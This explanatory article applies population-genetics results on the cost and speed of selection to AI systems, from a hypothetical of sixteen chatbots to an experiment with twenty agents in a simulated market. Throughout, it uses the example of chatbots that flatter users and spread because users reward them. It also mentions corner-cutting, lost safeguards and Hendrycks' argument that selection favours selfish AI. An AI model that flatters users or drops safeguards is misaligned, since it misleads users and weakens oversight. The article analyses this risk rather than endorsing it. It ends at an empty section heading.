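# How fast selection can spread traits among competing AI systems

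## What does it mean for a trait to spread among AI systems by selection?

Selection is the change in a population that happens when some members leave more copies than others. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how biological populations change, has results on how fast selection can act. AI systems form populations too. Companies run many versions of a chatbot or an agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user), customers adopt some and abandon others, and developers build the next version from whatever did well. A trait that gets a system copied becomes more common, even if nobody wanted it.

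### Sixteen chatbots

In a hypothetical example, a company runs sixteen chatbots that are identical except that one flatters its users. At the end of each round, the company ranks the chatbots by user ratings, drops the lower eight, and makes two copies of each of the upper eight. Users like flattery, so flatterers always rank in the upper half, while chance determines how the others rank. The second round starts with two flatterers, the third with four, and the fourth with eight. After the fourth round, all sixteen chatbots flatter, even though the company selected only for high ratings.

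A *trait* is any property on which the AI systems in a population differ, here flattery. A *generation* is the time the population takes to replace itself once, here one round. *Fixation* is the point at which every member has the trait, and the company's chatbots reach it after four generations. By then all sixteen also belong to one *lineage*, meaning a system together with everything copied or derived from it. If the original flatterer was also bad at arithmetic, all sixteen chatbots now are too, even though no user preferred that.

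*Fitness* is the number of copies or successors a variant leaves or, for a product, how fast its share of use grows. A flatterer leaves two copies per round. In the first round, the fifteen plain chatbots compete for the seven remaining places and leave fourteen copies, an average of 0.93 each. The *selection coefficient*, written s, is the proportional advantage of one variant over its rivals in one generation. The ratio of 2 to 0.93 is 2.14, so s is 1.14, which means the flatterer leaves 114% more copies than its rivals. That is very high by biological standards. Geneticists treat the gene variant that lets many Scandinavian adults digest milk as a case of strong selection, and estimates of its s range from 0.09 to 0.19.

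A trait's coefficient, s, and its current share, p, together determine how much it spreads in one generation. In the standard formula, which *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) restates, the gain in share is sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp). With p at 1/16 and s at 1.14, the share doubles to 1/8, as in the story. With s at 0.1, it would have risen only from 6.25% to 6.8%. Under the company's rule, s rises as the trait spreads, to 1.33 in the second round and 2 in the third, because flatterers take up more of a fixed number of places, whereas simple models usually hold s constant.

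The last term is the *bit*, the information gained by ruling out half of a set of equally likely possibilities. Singling out one chatbot among sixteen takes four halvings, or four bits, and the company supplied one bit per round by discarding half its chatbots. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) measures selection pressure the same way. If two parents have sixteen offspring and only two survive to breed, the selection pressure is three bits. (Some papers use nats, which are based on natural logarithms; one bit is 0.69 nats.) A rarer trait needs more bits, but the number grows slowly. One flatterer among 1,024 chatbots would take over in ten rounds, and one among a million in about twenty.

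### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three requirements: individuals must differ (variation), different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and the success of parents must correlate with the success of their offspring (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's account perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process.

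Lewontin deliberately left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it can be genetic or cultural. His argument also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Similarly, when two AI assistants compete in a growing market, the slower-growing one can lose market share without losing any users.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems, partly by checking AI development against the conditions for natural selection. Variation arises because many companies and users adapt models to their own purposes, with different goals and restrictions. Heredity is easy to satisfy, since developers can copy a system, modify an earlier one, or train a new one from scratch with the same data and architecture. Differential reproduction occurs because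 people copy, imitate and use some systems more than others.

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) grants that machine learning routinely uses forms of selection but argues that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, because many models are single, monolithic entities that cannot generate it. This is true of one frozen model, whose internal parameters stay the same however many people use it. The objection is weaker for a population in which rival laboratories train different models and customers write different instructions for them. Still, most variation among AI systems begins when somebody decides to make a new version, whereas genes mutate without anyone deciding that they should.

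A recent experiment met all three conditions with a simple setup. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The agents answered arithmetic problems for pay, and in one version of the market they also paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent took its place, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In eight of ten runs, every agent remaining after 25 rounds descended from a single founder.

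For comparison, Pilgrim and colleagues ran ten populations in which they removed two random agents each round and picked parents at random. This kept variation, heredity and about the same rate of turnover, but took away differential reproduction. None of the populations ended with a single founding lineage, and on average 6.7 survived. Chance alone, which biologists call drift, still eliminated about two thirds of the founding lineages, so the loss of some lineages doesn't prove selection.

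### Three arenas

Selection acts on AI systems in at least three places, which differ in what makes up the population, who does the choosing, and how long a generation lasts.

| Arena | Members of the population | What passes on the trait | Who chooses | One generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Competing products | New versions, and imitation by rivals | Users and corporate buyers | A release cycle |
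| Deployment | Running agents and their prompts | Copied prompts, settings and stored memory | The operator | One turnover of agents |
| Training | Candidate models and variants | Copied or adjusted model parameters | Developers and automated scorers | One round of selection |

Markets are the slowest and most familiar of the three. In Hendrycks's example, users left Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then built its next browser, Edge, on the technology underlying Google's Chrome. Chrome's traits thus spread to a rival's product as well as to its own later versions. Biologists would call the spread to a rival's product horizontal transfer. AI developers do the same through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

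The other two arenas, training and deployment, are less visible from outside. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) points out that selection is already routine in both. A training loop can run many instances of a model, carry forward those whose actions earned a reward, and discard the rest. Deployed agents that finish their work get more of it from the same customers, and those that violate a platform's rules lose their access. Brennan and colleagues use "lineage" to mean either the deployed instances of a model family or the successive versions of an agent's configuration.

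A trait can spread in deployment only if the agents differ in something that the operator copies, such as a prompt, stored notes or extra training. If a hundred agents run the same model with the same prompt and no memory, and the operator shuts down the fifty that failed today, the remaining fifty have the same traits as those it shut down and succeeded only by luck.

One kind of selection can also favor a trait that another kind works against. For example, users may reward flattery while the developer tests for it and discards the candidates that show it. Whether flattery spreads then depends on which kind of selection is stronger and which happens more often.

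### Spreading a trait and building one

The flattering system existed before the company's first cull. Selection only multiplied it, which is much easier than building a complicated ability that no system has yet.

Arthur illustrates the harder job with an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Someone who spins every wheel at random once a second can expect to wait about 10²⁵ years for one particular phrase. If each wheel stays in place once it shows the right letter, the wait falls to about ten minutes, even if the wheels have to be solved one at a time (23 wheels at 26 tries each takes 598 seconds). Selection that builds on earlier results can therefore reach targets that a random search would not reach in any realistic time.

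It still has to do far more work than the chatbot company did, since the phrase takes 108 bits and the flatterer takes four. The lock also depends on two conditions that the flatterer didn't. A partly right phrase must already have an advantage over a wrong one, and the right letters must stay in place while the others keep changing. Arthur shows that above a certain error rate, the search loses correct letters as fast as it finds them and does no better than guessing.

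Yudkowsky, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), is therefore sceptical about selection outside biology. Some companies go bankrupt, but bankruptcy supplies only a handful of bits of information, while the complex features of a successful company take hundreds of bits to specify and come mostly from human design. Building such features by selection alone would require very faithful copying and frequent replacement over many generations. A reader replied in the comments that a single step of selection can be bad enough. If self-replicating machines had a circuit that told them when to stop, one machine with a broken circuit would become the ancestor of nearly all later machines, even though selection had built nothing new.

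Both points seem correct, and the second is more pressing for AI. Flattery, corner-cutting and the absence of a safeguard are easy to copy once a system has them.

How fast selection spreads a trait depends heavily on how common the trait is at the start. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population that adapts by selection alone. In this model, selection can only multiply individuals who already behave in the best way, so the behaviour can take arbitrarily long to spread if those individuals are rare enough at the start. When individuals can also learn and pass on what they have learned, the time no longer depends on that initial rarity. AI systems learn in training, so a limit on selection does not necessarily limit every way their behaviour can change.

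### Why the speed matters

An unwanted trait is easiest to remove while it is rare, but that is also when it is hardest to notice. When s is 0.1, a trait found in 1% of systems gains only 0.1 percentage points in a generation, while one found in half of them gains 2.4 points. A trait can therefore stay too rare for any survey to detect for many generations, then become the norm in comparatively few.

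After fixation, selection cannot remove the trait. If the users of the sixteen chatbots grow tired of flattery, they have no plain chatbot left to prefer, and the company has to build one or restore an old version.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless case of selection during training. The company's models grew fond of metaphors about goblins and similar creatures, and the habit strengthened from one model generation to the next. OpenAI traced it to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which it had unknowingly given high rewards to such metaphors. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reports that the first signs came after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when a check of the chatbot's verbal habits showed that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175%. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed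 a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports a bigger rise after GPT-5.4, and an investigation found the first link to the cause only then. GPT-5.5 still had the habit in early testing. The trait lasted through several releases even though anyone who read the answers could see it. A trait that appears only in unusual situations, or that users mistake for good service, would presumably last longer.

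Several authors expect the time for such corrections to shrink. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters, rather than the number of years, and that several AI generations could fit into minutes. Luc Steels, who with Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry has warned about AI systems that evolve, calls their potential speed "deeply alarming" in a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, and Müller hopes in the same release that regulation will come in time. None of them estimates how fast a trait would spread, so it is hard to say what "in time" would mean. An upper limit on how fast a trait can spread is also a lower limit on how long developers and regulators have to find it. A regulator who needs a year to act has time to respond to a trait that takes forty release cycles to reach fixation. If the trait needs only four turnovers of agents, and an operator replaces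 its agents every hour, it will reach fixation in four hours, before the same regulator hears about it.

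## How much selection does it take to fix one trait?

The time a trait takes to reach fixation, when every member of the population has it, depends on how many members without it must be eliminated in total and how many are eliminated each generation. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated this total in 1957 in *The Cost of Natural Selection*, reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990). The total is called the *cost of selection*, and it counts only members eliminated because they lack the trait. Haldane found that it depends mostly on how rare the trait is at the start, and hardly at all on the size of the trait's advantage.

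### Counting the losses

Suppose a population always has N systems. A share p of them, the carriers, have the trait, and the rest are rivals. Whenever a rival fails, a copy of a random member replaces it. With probability p, the copy has the trait and the carriers' share rises by 1/N. Otherwise the share stays the same. Each rival's failure therefore raises the share by p/N on average.

While one system in twenty has the trait, it takes about twenty losses to gain one carrier. Once half have it, two losses are enough. In general, raising the share by a small amount dp takes N dp/p losses, and adding these up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives the total:

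losses = N ∫ dp/p = N ln(1/p₀)

For twenty systems and one initial carrier, that is 60 losses, or three times the whole population. Most of them come early. The trait needs 46 losses to get from one carrier to ten and only 14 more to reach everyone. (The formula treats the share as rising smoothly. Counting carriers one by one, with each replacement copied from the nineteen survivors, gives an average of 67.)

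The selection coefficient s cancels out of the total. When s is small, the population loses about s(1 − p)N rivals per generation, and each loss raises the trait's share p by p/N, so the share rises by sp(1 − p) per generation, as in the standard formula. If s drops from 0.1 to 0.01, a tenth as many rivals fail in each generation, and the trait takes ten times as many generations to fix. Kimura and Crow (1969), in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, show that the total stays the same even if s changes along the way, as long as it stays positive.

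Fixing a trait takes fewer removals when selection is very strong. By Haldane's more exact formula, the number falls by more than a quarter when carriers are twice as fit as their rivals. In the example of the sixteen chatbots, the company dropped eight in each of four rounds, 32 in all, whereas N ln(1/p₀) gives 44. The total was lower because the company removed all eight before making any copies, so the copies came from a group with a higher share of flatterers.

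Chance increases the losses needed to fix a trait, because a rare trait can die out before selection spreads it. Kimura and Crow calculate that this adds losses equal to about one population when the population is large and the trait very rare. With 10,000 members, a single carrier and s at 0.01, the trait has only about a 2% chance of taking over. The average losses per successful takeover rise from 9.2 to 10.2 times the population size, because they include losses from the times the trait died out.

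The logarithm also appears outside genetics. Piñero, Sowinski and colleagues (2025), in *Information bounds production in replicator systems*, model self-copying molecules that compete for one raw material in a tank with a steady flow. The fastest copier eventually displaces the others. Until it does, the tank produces less than it could, and part of the shortfall is proportional to ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is the winner's starting share. The result does not depend on the losers' copying rates.

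### The cost as information

Spreading flattery from one chatbot in sixteen to all of them took four bits of selection. For any starting share p₀, the number of bits is log₂(1/p₀), which is Haldane's logarithm in other units. The geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed this out in 1961. De Vladar and Barton (2011) write in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* that Haldane's cost is exactly the information a population gains by fixing a variant. Before selection, a randomly chosen member has the trait with probability p₀, and afterwards it has the trait with certainty. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, an essay from the MATS programme for AI alignment research, identifies the cost with surprisal, the standard measure of how much one learns from finding out that an event of probability p₀ has happened.

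So when replacements are copied at random, every bit takes 0.69N losses. The last column of the table gives the number of losses needed when only carriers are copied.

| Starting share p₀ | Information gained, log₂(1/p₀) | Losses if replacements copy a random member | Losses if replacements copy only carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.69N | 0.5N |
| 1/20 | 4.3 bits | 3.0N | 0.95N |
| 1/1,000 | 10 bits | 6.9N | 0.999N |
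| 1/1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 13.8N | just under N |

The bits measure how far selection has narrowed a population, not how complicated the result is. A simple habit and an elaborate skill take the same number of bits to fix if they start out equally rare. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, nevertheless used the conversion to estimate that evolution had accumulated 0.29 bits of information per generation, for a total of about 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian period began some 500 million years ago.

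Totals of this kind are easy to get wrong. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) examine a common method, which counts two bits for every position in a genome where a change would do harm. They apply it to a model in which every position affects the usefulness of all the others. In this model, a genome of five million positions gets stuck after about 17 improvements, because any further single change makes it worse. The method then gives a total of ten million bits from selection, although almost the whole sequence is still random.

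### Copying only from carriers

When replacements are copied at random, most losses don't spread the trait, because while it is rare nearly every failed rival is replaced by another rival. If replacements are copied only from carriers, each loss turns one rival into a carrier, so N(1 − p₀) losses are enough to fix the trait. With twenty systems, one of them a carrier, that takes 19 losses instead of 60. Haldane's formula gives the same answer in the limiting case where rivals leave no offspring.

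This is how a breeder works, and the reduction in losses is greatest for the rarest traits. Starting from one in a million, the breeder needs about a fourteenth of the losses. But somebody or something has to pick out the carriers. The company with sixteen chatbots partly did this by ranking them on user ratings. In the twenty-agent market of Pilgrim and colleagues, copying only from the most profitable agents also partly did this.

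Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure the amount of selection differently and find the breeder's method less efficient. Their measure includes all of selection's effects on the path a population takes, as well as on where it ends up. If only carriers may reproduce, fixation takes a single generation, and the population gains only one bit per unit of selection. Weaker selection gains more bits per unit. The two results are compatible because a method can require few losses and still move a population far from the path it would have taken by chance. The number of losses is the relevant measure of how many systems must be replaced before every system has the trait.

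### Haldane's dilemma

Haldane wanted to know why evolution is slow. His main example was the peppered moth. Soot had blackened tree trunks in industrial England, so birds ate the pale moths, which now stood out, and a dark form took over. Birds could halve the frequency of the conspicuous form in a single day. A species can survive selection that strong on one trait. But if ten other independent traits had been under equally strong selection at the same time, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived, and the moth would presumably have died out.

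For organisms that reproduce by copying, Haldane estimated that replacing one gene typically takes selective deaths equal to ten times the population. Animals carry two copies of each gene, and a useful new variant may have little effect until both copies are new, so he used 30 as a representative figure for animals. He also guessed that a species can usually give up about a tenth of its reproductive capacity to selection in each generation. Dividing 30 by 0.1 gives 300 generations for each gene replaced. Two species that differ in a thousand genes would then need at least 300,000 generations to separate, which seemed to him to agree with the fossil record. He expected that his conclusions "will probably need drastic revision".

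Baake and Wakolbinger (2015), in *Feller's Contributions to Mathematical Biology*, describe how the first measurements of molecular variation, in the 1960s, showed far more of it than anyone had expected. If selection were responsible for most of it, the cost of selection would be impossibly high, a conflict that became known as Haldane's dilemma. Kimura concluded in 1968 that most molecular differences neither help nor harm and have spread by drift. This neutral theory is now widely accepted for a large fraction of molecular variation, but Baake and Wakolbinger note that the case for it now rests on how well neutrality predicts the observed patterns rather than on Haldane's cost.

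Others have questioned Haldane's accounting. In 1967 the mathematician William Feller objected that Haldane had tracked shares of the population instead of actual numbers. If carriers exactly replace themselves while rivals dwindle and nobody fills the gaps, the population loses only the rivals it started with, N(1 − p₀) of them, and ends up smaller. Haldane's sum can exceed the number of rivals ever born. As Baake and Wakolbinger explain, Feller found that Haldane's figure is correct if newcomers keep the population at full size and arrive in the same proportions as the current members. The random copying in the derivation above meets both conditions.

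Kimura and Crow defended Haldane on this point. They argued that food and space usually hold a natural population at a steady size, and that the cost of selection measures the surplus offspring the population must produce to stay at that size while selection proceeds. A species without enough surplus need not shrink, because it can replace its genes more slowly. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane’s dilemma applies only to hard selection* limits the dilemma to cases where survival depends on a member's absolute quality. Under soft selection, the best members available fill a fixed number of places. Most members would have missed out on a place anyway, so selection changes which members die without adding deaths.

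The company with sixteen chatbots practises soft selection. It drops eight per round whether or not any of them flatter, and it can replace them within minutes. Haldane's cost still measures how much of that turnover has to favour the trait. But the limit of a tenth per generation was based on what animal populations can sustain, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for software.

A further reply concerns traits that spread together. Kimura's calculations multiplied the disadvantages of many separate genes, an assumption that Baake and Wakolbinger call completely unrealistic. With Tomoko Ohta, Kimura obtained a cost of 10⁷⁸ in this way. Under truncation selection, by contrast, each member gets one overall score and everyone below a cutoff goes, so a single loss can remove many inferior variants at once. De Vladar and Barton point out that this works much better with sexual reproduction,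 which reshuffles genes, than with plain copying. AI systems that an operator copies whole are in the less efficient group. (How many traits selection can handle at once is a matter for the next section.)

Copying a successful system whole also spreads its other traits, as with the flatterer that was bad at arithmetic. TalkOrigins' *Claim CB121*, a rebuttal of a popular version of the dilemma about humans and apes, lists this hitchhiking as one reason two species can differ in more genes than selection favoured. Haldane considered a related case in bacteria. If three useful mutations each occur in one bacterium in 10,000, about one in 10¹² has all three. Fixing its descendants takes selective deaths equal to 27.6 times the population, the same as fixing the three mutations one after another, though it may be quicker. Only traits that selection never favoured can spread without additional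 deaths, if the winner happens to have them.

### Regret

Kimura's equation between cost and information assumes that one variant stays the best throughout. McGee's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Natural selection as the process of accumulating adaptive information*, tests and reworks the theory. Experiments on *E. coli* bacteria with mutations in *rpoB*, a gene for the enzyme that reads DNA, contradicted Kimura's basic theory. McGee replaces Kimura's cost with *regret*, a term from machine learning theory. A learner's regret is how much worse it did over a series of rounds than it would have done with some fixed choice, usually the best one in hindsight. Here the population is the learner, and each variant's share of the population is the stake placed on it.

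A short calculation shows why this helps. In each generation, selection multiplies a variant's share by w/w̄, where w is the variant's fitness and w̄ the population's average. Taking logarithms and adding up over all generations gives

sum of (ln w − ln w̄) = ln(final share / starting share)

The left side is the population's regret, which is how far its growth fell behind the variant's. Since no share can exceed 1, the regret is at most ln(1/p₀), and it reaches that value at fixation. In the example of the sixteen chatbots, the flatterers left twice as many copies as the average in each of four rounds, so the regret is 4 ln 2 = ln 16 ≈ 2.77. This bound is the same logarithm that Haldane found, but it holds even when s is large or fitness changes.

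McGee's bounds apply when the environment fluctuates randomly or changes arbitrarily, and when a variant's fitness depends on how common it is. The *E. coli* results that had contradicted Kimura's theory agreed with these bounds. The analysis also showed that no other method of learning can consistently beat selection at this task in the long run. The wider scope matters for AI systems because users' tastes change, and a flattering chatbot may stand out less once its competitors flatter too.

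### Traits that are already common

Haldane assumed a starting share of around one in 10,000. That made sense for a gene that had been harmful until the environment changed, since selection would have kept it rare. Kimura and Crow note that the cost of selection drops sharply if evolution works mostly on variants that are already common. It is 2.3 times the population from a start of one in ten, compared with 9.2 times from one in 10,000. A slow change in the environment also lowers the cost. In one of their examples, a variant goes from a 1% disadvantage to a 1% advantage over 20,000 generations instead of all at once. The variant is then more common by the time it becomes advantageous, and the cost falls from 13.8 to 11.3 times the population.

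AI developers often choose among candidates that share many traits, because they trained them on similar data with similar methods. If half the candidates already flatter users, fixing flattery takes only one bit of selection. Even with random copying, the losses come to 0.69N, less than one full turnover of the population. A developer who expects an unwanted trait to need long, heavy selection is assuming that it starts out rare.

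Screening candidates before selection begins raises the number of losses needed to fix a trait by less than one might hope. Removing nine in ten carriers adds 2.3N losses if replacements are copied at random, whatever the trait's original share. If replacements are copied only from carriers, it adds almost none. For a trait that starts at a share of 1/20, the total rises from 0.95N to 0.995N. Selection cannot spread a trait that no candidate has, but one remaining carrier can be enough. A developer who tests twenty candidates, keeps the best one and builds every later version from it has fixed all of that candidate's traits, including any the tests did not measure, by discarding nineteen candidates.

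## How much can selection change in one generation?

Fixing a trait, or spreading it to the whole population, takes log₂(1/p₀) bits of selection, where p₀ is the fraction that has the trait at the start. Each generation supplies a limited number of bits. An operator who keeps half of a population supplies one bit, and an operator who keeps a tenth supplies 3.3. Researchers have disputed since the 1990s whether such figures set a real speed limit, and the published limits for humans differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Much of the disagreement depends on whether members of a population exchange parts of their genomes, as sexual species do, or only copy themselves whole.

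### The basic bound

As in the calculation of regret, selection multiplies the share qᵢ of each type i by its fitness wᵢ relative to the population's average, w̄:

qᵢ′ = qᵢ wᵢ / w̄

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, starts from this equation and shows that the change it describes is also a gain in information, because the population's make-up comes to reflect what its environment rewards. The usual measure of such a gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, one takes log₂(qᵢ′/qᵢ) for each type and averages over the new population. Since qᵢ′/qᵢ equals wᵢ/w̄, no type contributes more than the fittest one does, and the average can't exceed that either:

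gain ≤ log₂(w_max / w̄)

When an operator keeps a fraction f of the candidates, each survivor's share grows by a factor of 1/f, so the gain is log₂(1/f) bits. Keeping 10 of 100 gives 3.3 bits. Small differences in fitness give much less. If half the systems have a trait with a fitness advantage s of 0.1, carriers leave 1.1 copies against an average of 1.05, and the bound for that generation is 0.07 bits. As long as systems copy themselves whole, the bounds for successive generations add up. For a single trait that starts at share p₀ and goes to fixation, they total exactly log₂(1/p₀), which is the cost of selection that Haldane and Kimura calculated.

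All the traits under selection have to share these bits. Suppose that half of the 100 candidates are polite, half are fast and half are accurate, and that the three traits occur independently. Twelve or thirteen candidates will have all three, so an operator who keeps ten can fix all three traits at once, which takes three bits. With a fourth such trait, only about six candidates have all four, so some of the ten survivors must lack at least one. The operator can also spread the bits across many traits. If there are a hundred such traits and the operator keeps the ten candidates with the most of them, each trait's share rises from 50% to about 59%.

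The sharing rule applies only to traits that vary independently, since a hitchhiking trait spreads along with a selected one without further selection. Luck also uses up bits. If the ten survivors only had easy customers, the operator has still picked ten out of a hundred, but any trait that spread did so by accident. Real selection therefore seldom reaches the upper bound.

### Worden's limit

Robert Worden applied similar reasoning to living species in his 1995 paper *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, and restated the result in a postscript of the same name (Worden, 2022). If each pair has N offspring on average and the population stays the same size, two of the N survive to replace their parents. The species then gains at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. With four offspring per pair, the limit is about one bit.

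Worden counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species with an even mix of blue and brown. Halving the spread of a trait such as weight, while keeping the same average, also adds one bit. All organs and behaviours share the same total, so Worden expects the design of the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. Worden therefore concludes that the human brain has gained very little new design information in the past two million years, compared with what mammalian brains already contained.

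The limit is a long-term average, and Worden describes how a species could exceed it for a while. Suppose a single gene had switched off eye development in moles but left the instructions for eyes intact. If their descendants returned to the light, they could recover a complete eye within a few generations, because reversing one switch takes far fewer bits of selection than evolving an eye from scratch.

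### MacKay's model and what recombination adds

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model with a very different result. Each member of the population has a genome of G positions, each good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains roughly one bit per generation. If it comes from recombination, in which each child takes part of its genome from one parent and the rest from the other, the gain is on the order of √G bits. For a human genome with about 10⁸ bits of information, that would be 10,000 bits per generation.

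Suppose G is 10,000 and the positions start out random. The average member has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50. The upper half averages about 40 more, so the first round of selection raises the population average by about 40. If the survivors only copy themselves, the second round raises it less, because the survivors are more alike than the original population was. Once the descendants of the best genome have taken over, only new mutations can improve on it.

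Recombination restores most of the lost variety. Two parents with 5,040 good positions each usually have many of them in different places, so some of their children inherit more good positions than either parent and others inherit fewer. Selection can again discard the children with fewer, and the average keeps rising by a few dozen positions per generation. A large population can get nearly all 10,000 positions right in a few hundred generations, whereas correcting one position per generation would take about 5,000 generations.

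MacKay blamed the conflict between the two results on Worden's model, in which a member's genome determines its chance of having children regardless of how good its rivals are. Worden calls this explanation a red herring and also objects that counting "good" positions requires an observer who already knows which ones are good, and that fitness isn't a sum. A protein works only if it folds correctly, and folding depends on the whole sequence in a complicated way. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any of its enzymes fails, so fitness behaves at least like a product. Useful variants also have to arise before selection can spread them, and harmful ones vastly outnumber them.

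Worden's objection that fitness effects multiply is not enough to refute MacKay's rate. If each good position multiplies fitness by the same small factor, the members with the most good positions still rank highest, and the same half of the population survives as when the effects are added. Parts that are useless without one another are a more serious problem for MacKay. Peck and Waxman's model, which gets stuck after about 17 improvements, is the extreme case. Without interactions between positions, a population in the same model always reaches the best possible genome. Real organisms lie between these extremes, so MacKay's rate shows what recombination can achieve under favourable conditions. Worden's 1995 paper doesn't rule out that rate, since Worden acknowledges that its mathematics was "not rigorous".

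### The 25-megabyte genome

In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky tried to use the speed limit to estimate how much of the human genome can be meaningful. He argued that mammals supply roughly one bit of selection per generation, which all the variants in the gene pool have to share. In the comments, one reader defended the figure as a result of information theory that holds for any self-reproducing organism, "even one based on RNA or silicon". If that were right, it would apply to AI systems too.

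The post next considers copying errors, which affect about one DNA base in 10⁸ per generation. Each harmful mutation, however mild, eventually causes one death, because a mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 can spread to about 10,000 carriers before it kills any. If each death also removes only one mutation, one bit of selection can keep about 10⁸ bases in working order. A base holds two bits, so the meaningful part of the genome would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

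Yudkowsky wrote a small simulation to test the argument, and the results contradicted it. In the program, parents mated at random, each pair had four children with randomly mixed genes, and the better half of the children survived. Under the one-bit argument, the amount of information that selection could preserve should have been inversely proportional to the mutation rate. Wei Dai, another commenter, rewrote the program to run faster and found that the amount was inversely proportional to the square of the mutation rate. In one run with 1,000 members, 1,000 positions and a mutation rate of 0.005, the population kept about 947 positions intact, compared with the roughly 200 expected under the argument. Yudkowsky added a warning to the top of the post and advised readers not to cite the calculation.

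In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky traces the error to the assumption that one death removes one mutation. Members with many harmful mutations are more likely to lose the competition, so each death removes more mutations than the average member carries. If members carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average, the better and worse halves of the population differ by something like 100. Removing the worse half, which is one bit of selection, therefore lowers the average by an amount of that order. This can continue only because random mating keeps producing some children with far more mutations than average and others with far fewer. When a commenter changed the program to asexual reproduction, the preserved information fell to about a third in the original test and followed the simple inverse relation after all.

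Wei Dai also posed a puzzle about how one bit can have such a large effect. A student who knows nothing about the subject has to answer, say, 100 true-or-false questions. A friend has stolen the answer key but can send the student only one bit. If the friend sends the answer to one question, the student can expect a score of 50.5. If the friend instead sends whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and the student gives that answer every time, the expected score is about 54.

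The student has received at most one bit. A hundred answers that are each 54% likely to be right together contain just under half a bit. A few bits can slightly improve a great many positions, so the number of improved positions is not a measure of the number of bits. This explains only part of the gap between MacKay and Worden, because the slight improvements accumulate in MacKay's model. After a few hundred generations, nearly every position is right, and the genome holds thousands of bits by either measure.

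Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* uses a thought experiment to define what to measure. Alice, an imprisoned geneticist, can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies may breed in each generation and releases them on an agreed day. Her colleague Bob catches one fly, reads its genome and decodes the message. The longest message Alice can send is the most information that selection can write into one genome and maintain against mutation.

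With recombination, Watkins finds a maximum number of bits proportional to 1/u², where u is the mutation rate. With plain copying, the maximum is of the order of log(N)/u for a population of N. If u is one in a thousand, the maximum is about 115,000 bits for a large recombining population and around 9,000 for a copying population of 500. Adding members to the copying population raises its maximum very little, and matching the recombining population would require a size that grows exponentially with 1/u. Yudkowsky's reasoning is therefore wrong for mammals but nearly right for populations without recombination.

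### Population size and weak selection

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved a more general bound in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They compare a population under selection with one that changes only by mutation and chance, and they measure how far selection shifts the probabilities of every possible make-up of the population. In one generation, this gain is at most

kN⟨C⟩

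Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for plain copying and 2 when selection picks both parents of each child. C is the per-member gain from the basic bound, which is the average of log₂(w/w̄) over the chosen parents. The brackets mean the expected value of C. C can't exceed log₂(w_max/w̄) or the variance of relative fitness divided by ln 2, so a population whose members have similar fitness gains little. If an operator keeps ten members out of 100 and fills all 100 places with their copies, C is 3.3 bits and the bound is 332 bits.

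The 332 bits describe the whole list of 100 members, while the 3.3 bits describe one member picked at random. The strength of selection affects how much of the 332 bits becomes a lasting change in what members inherit. The breeder who copies only carriers gains one bit per unit of C, whereas weak selection can approach N bits per unit. Some variants will take over a finite population by chance anyway, and a slight bias over many generations is enough to change which ones do.

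This favours traits that depend on many positions, each under weak selection. The researchers simulated a population of 40 members with 1,000 positions each, free recombination, and a 1% advantage for every good variant. Selection maintained 88 bits of information in the genomes, although C averaged only 0.0012 bits per generation. Any given position had a good variant only about two thirds of the time. In a similar simulation with 10,000 positions, removing recombination reduced the amount of information the population maintained for the same C.

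The bound allows very fast evolution. The researchers estimate that information equal to a tenth of the human genome could accumulate in about a million generations, even with a C of only 0.03. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and wasteful, and some probably reversed earlier changes.

### Selection as a noisy channel

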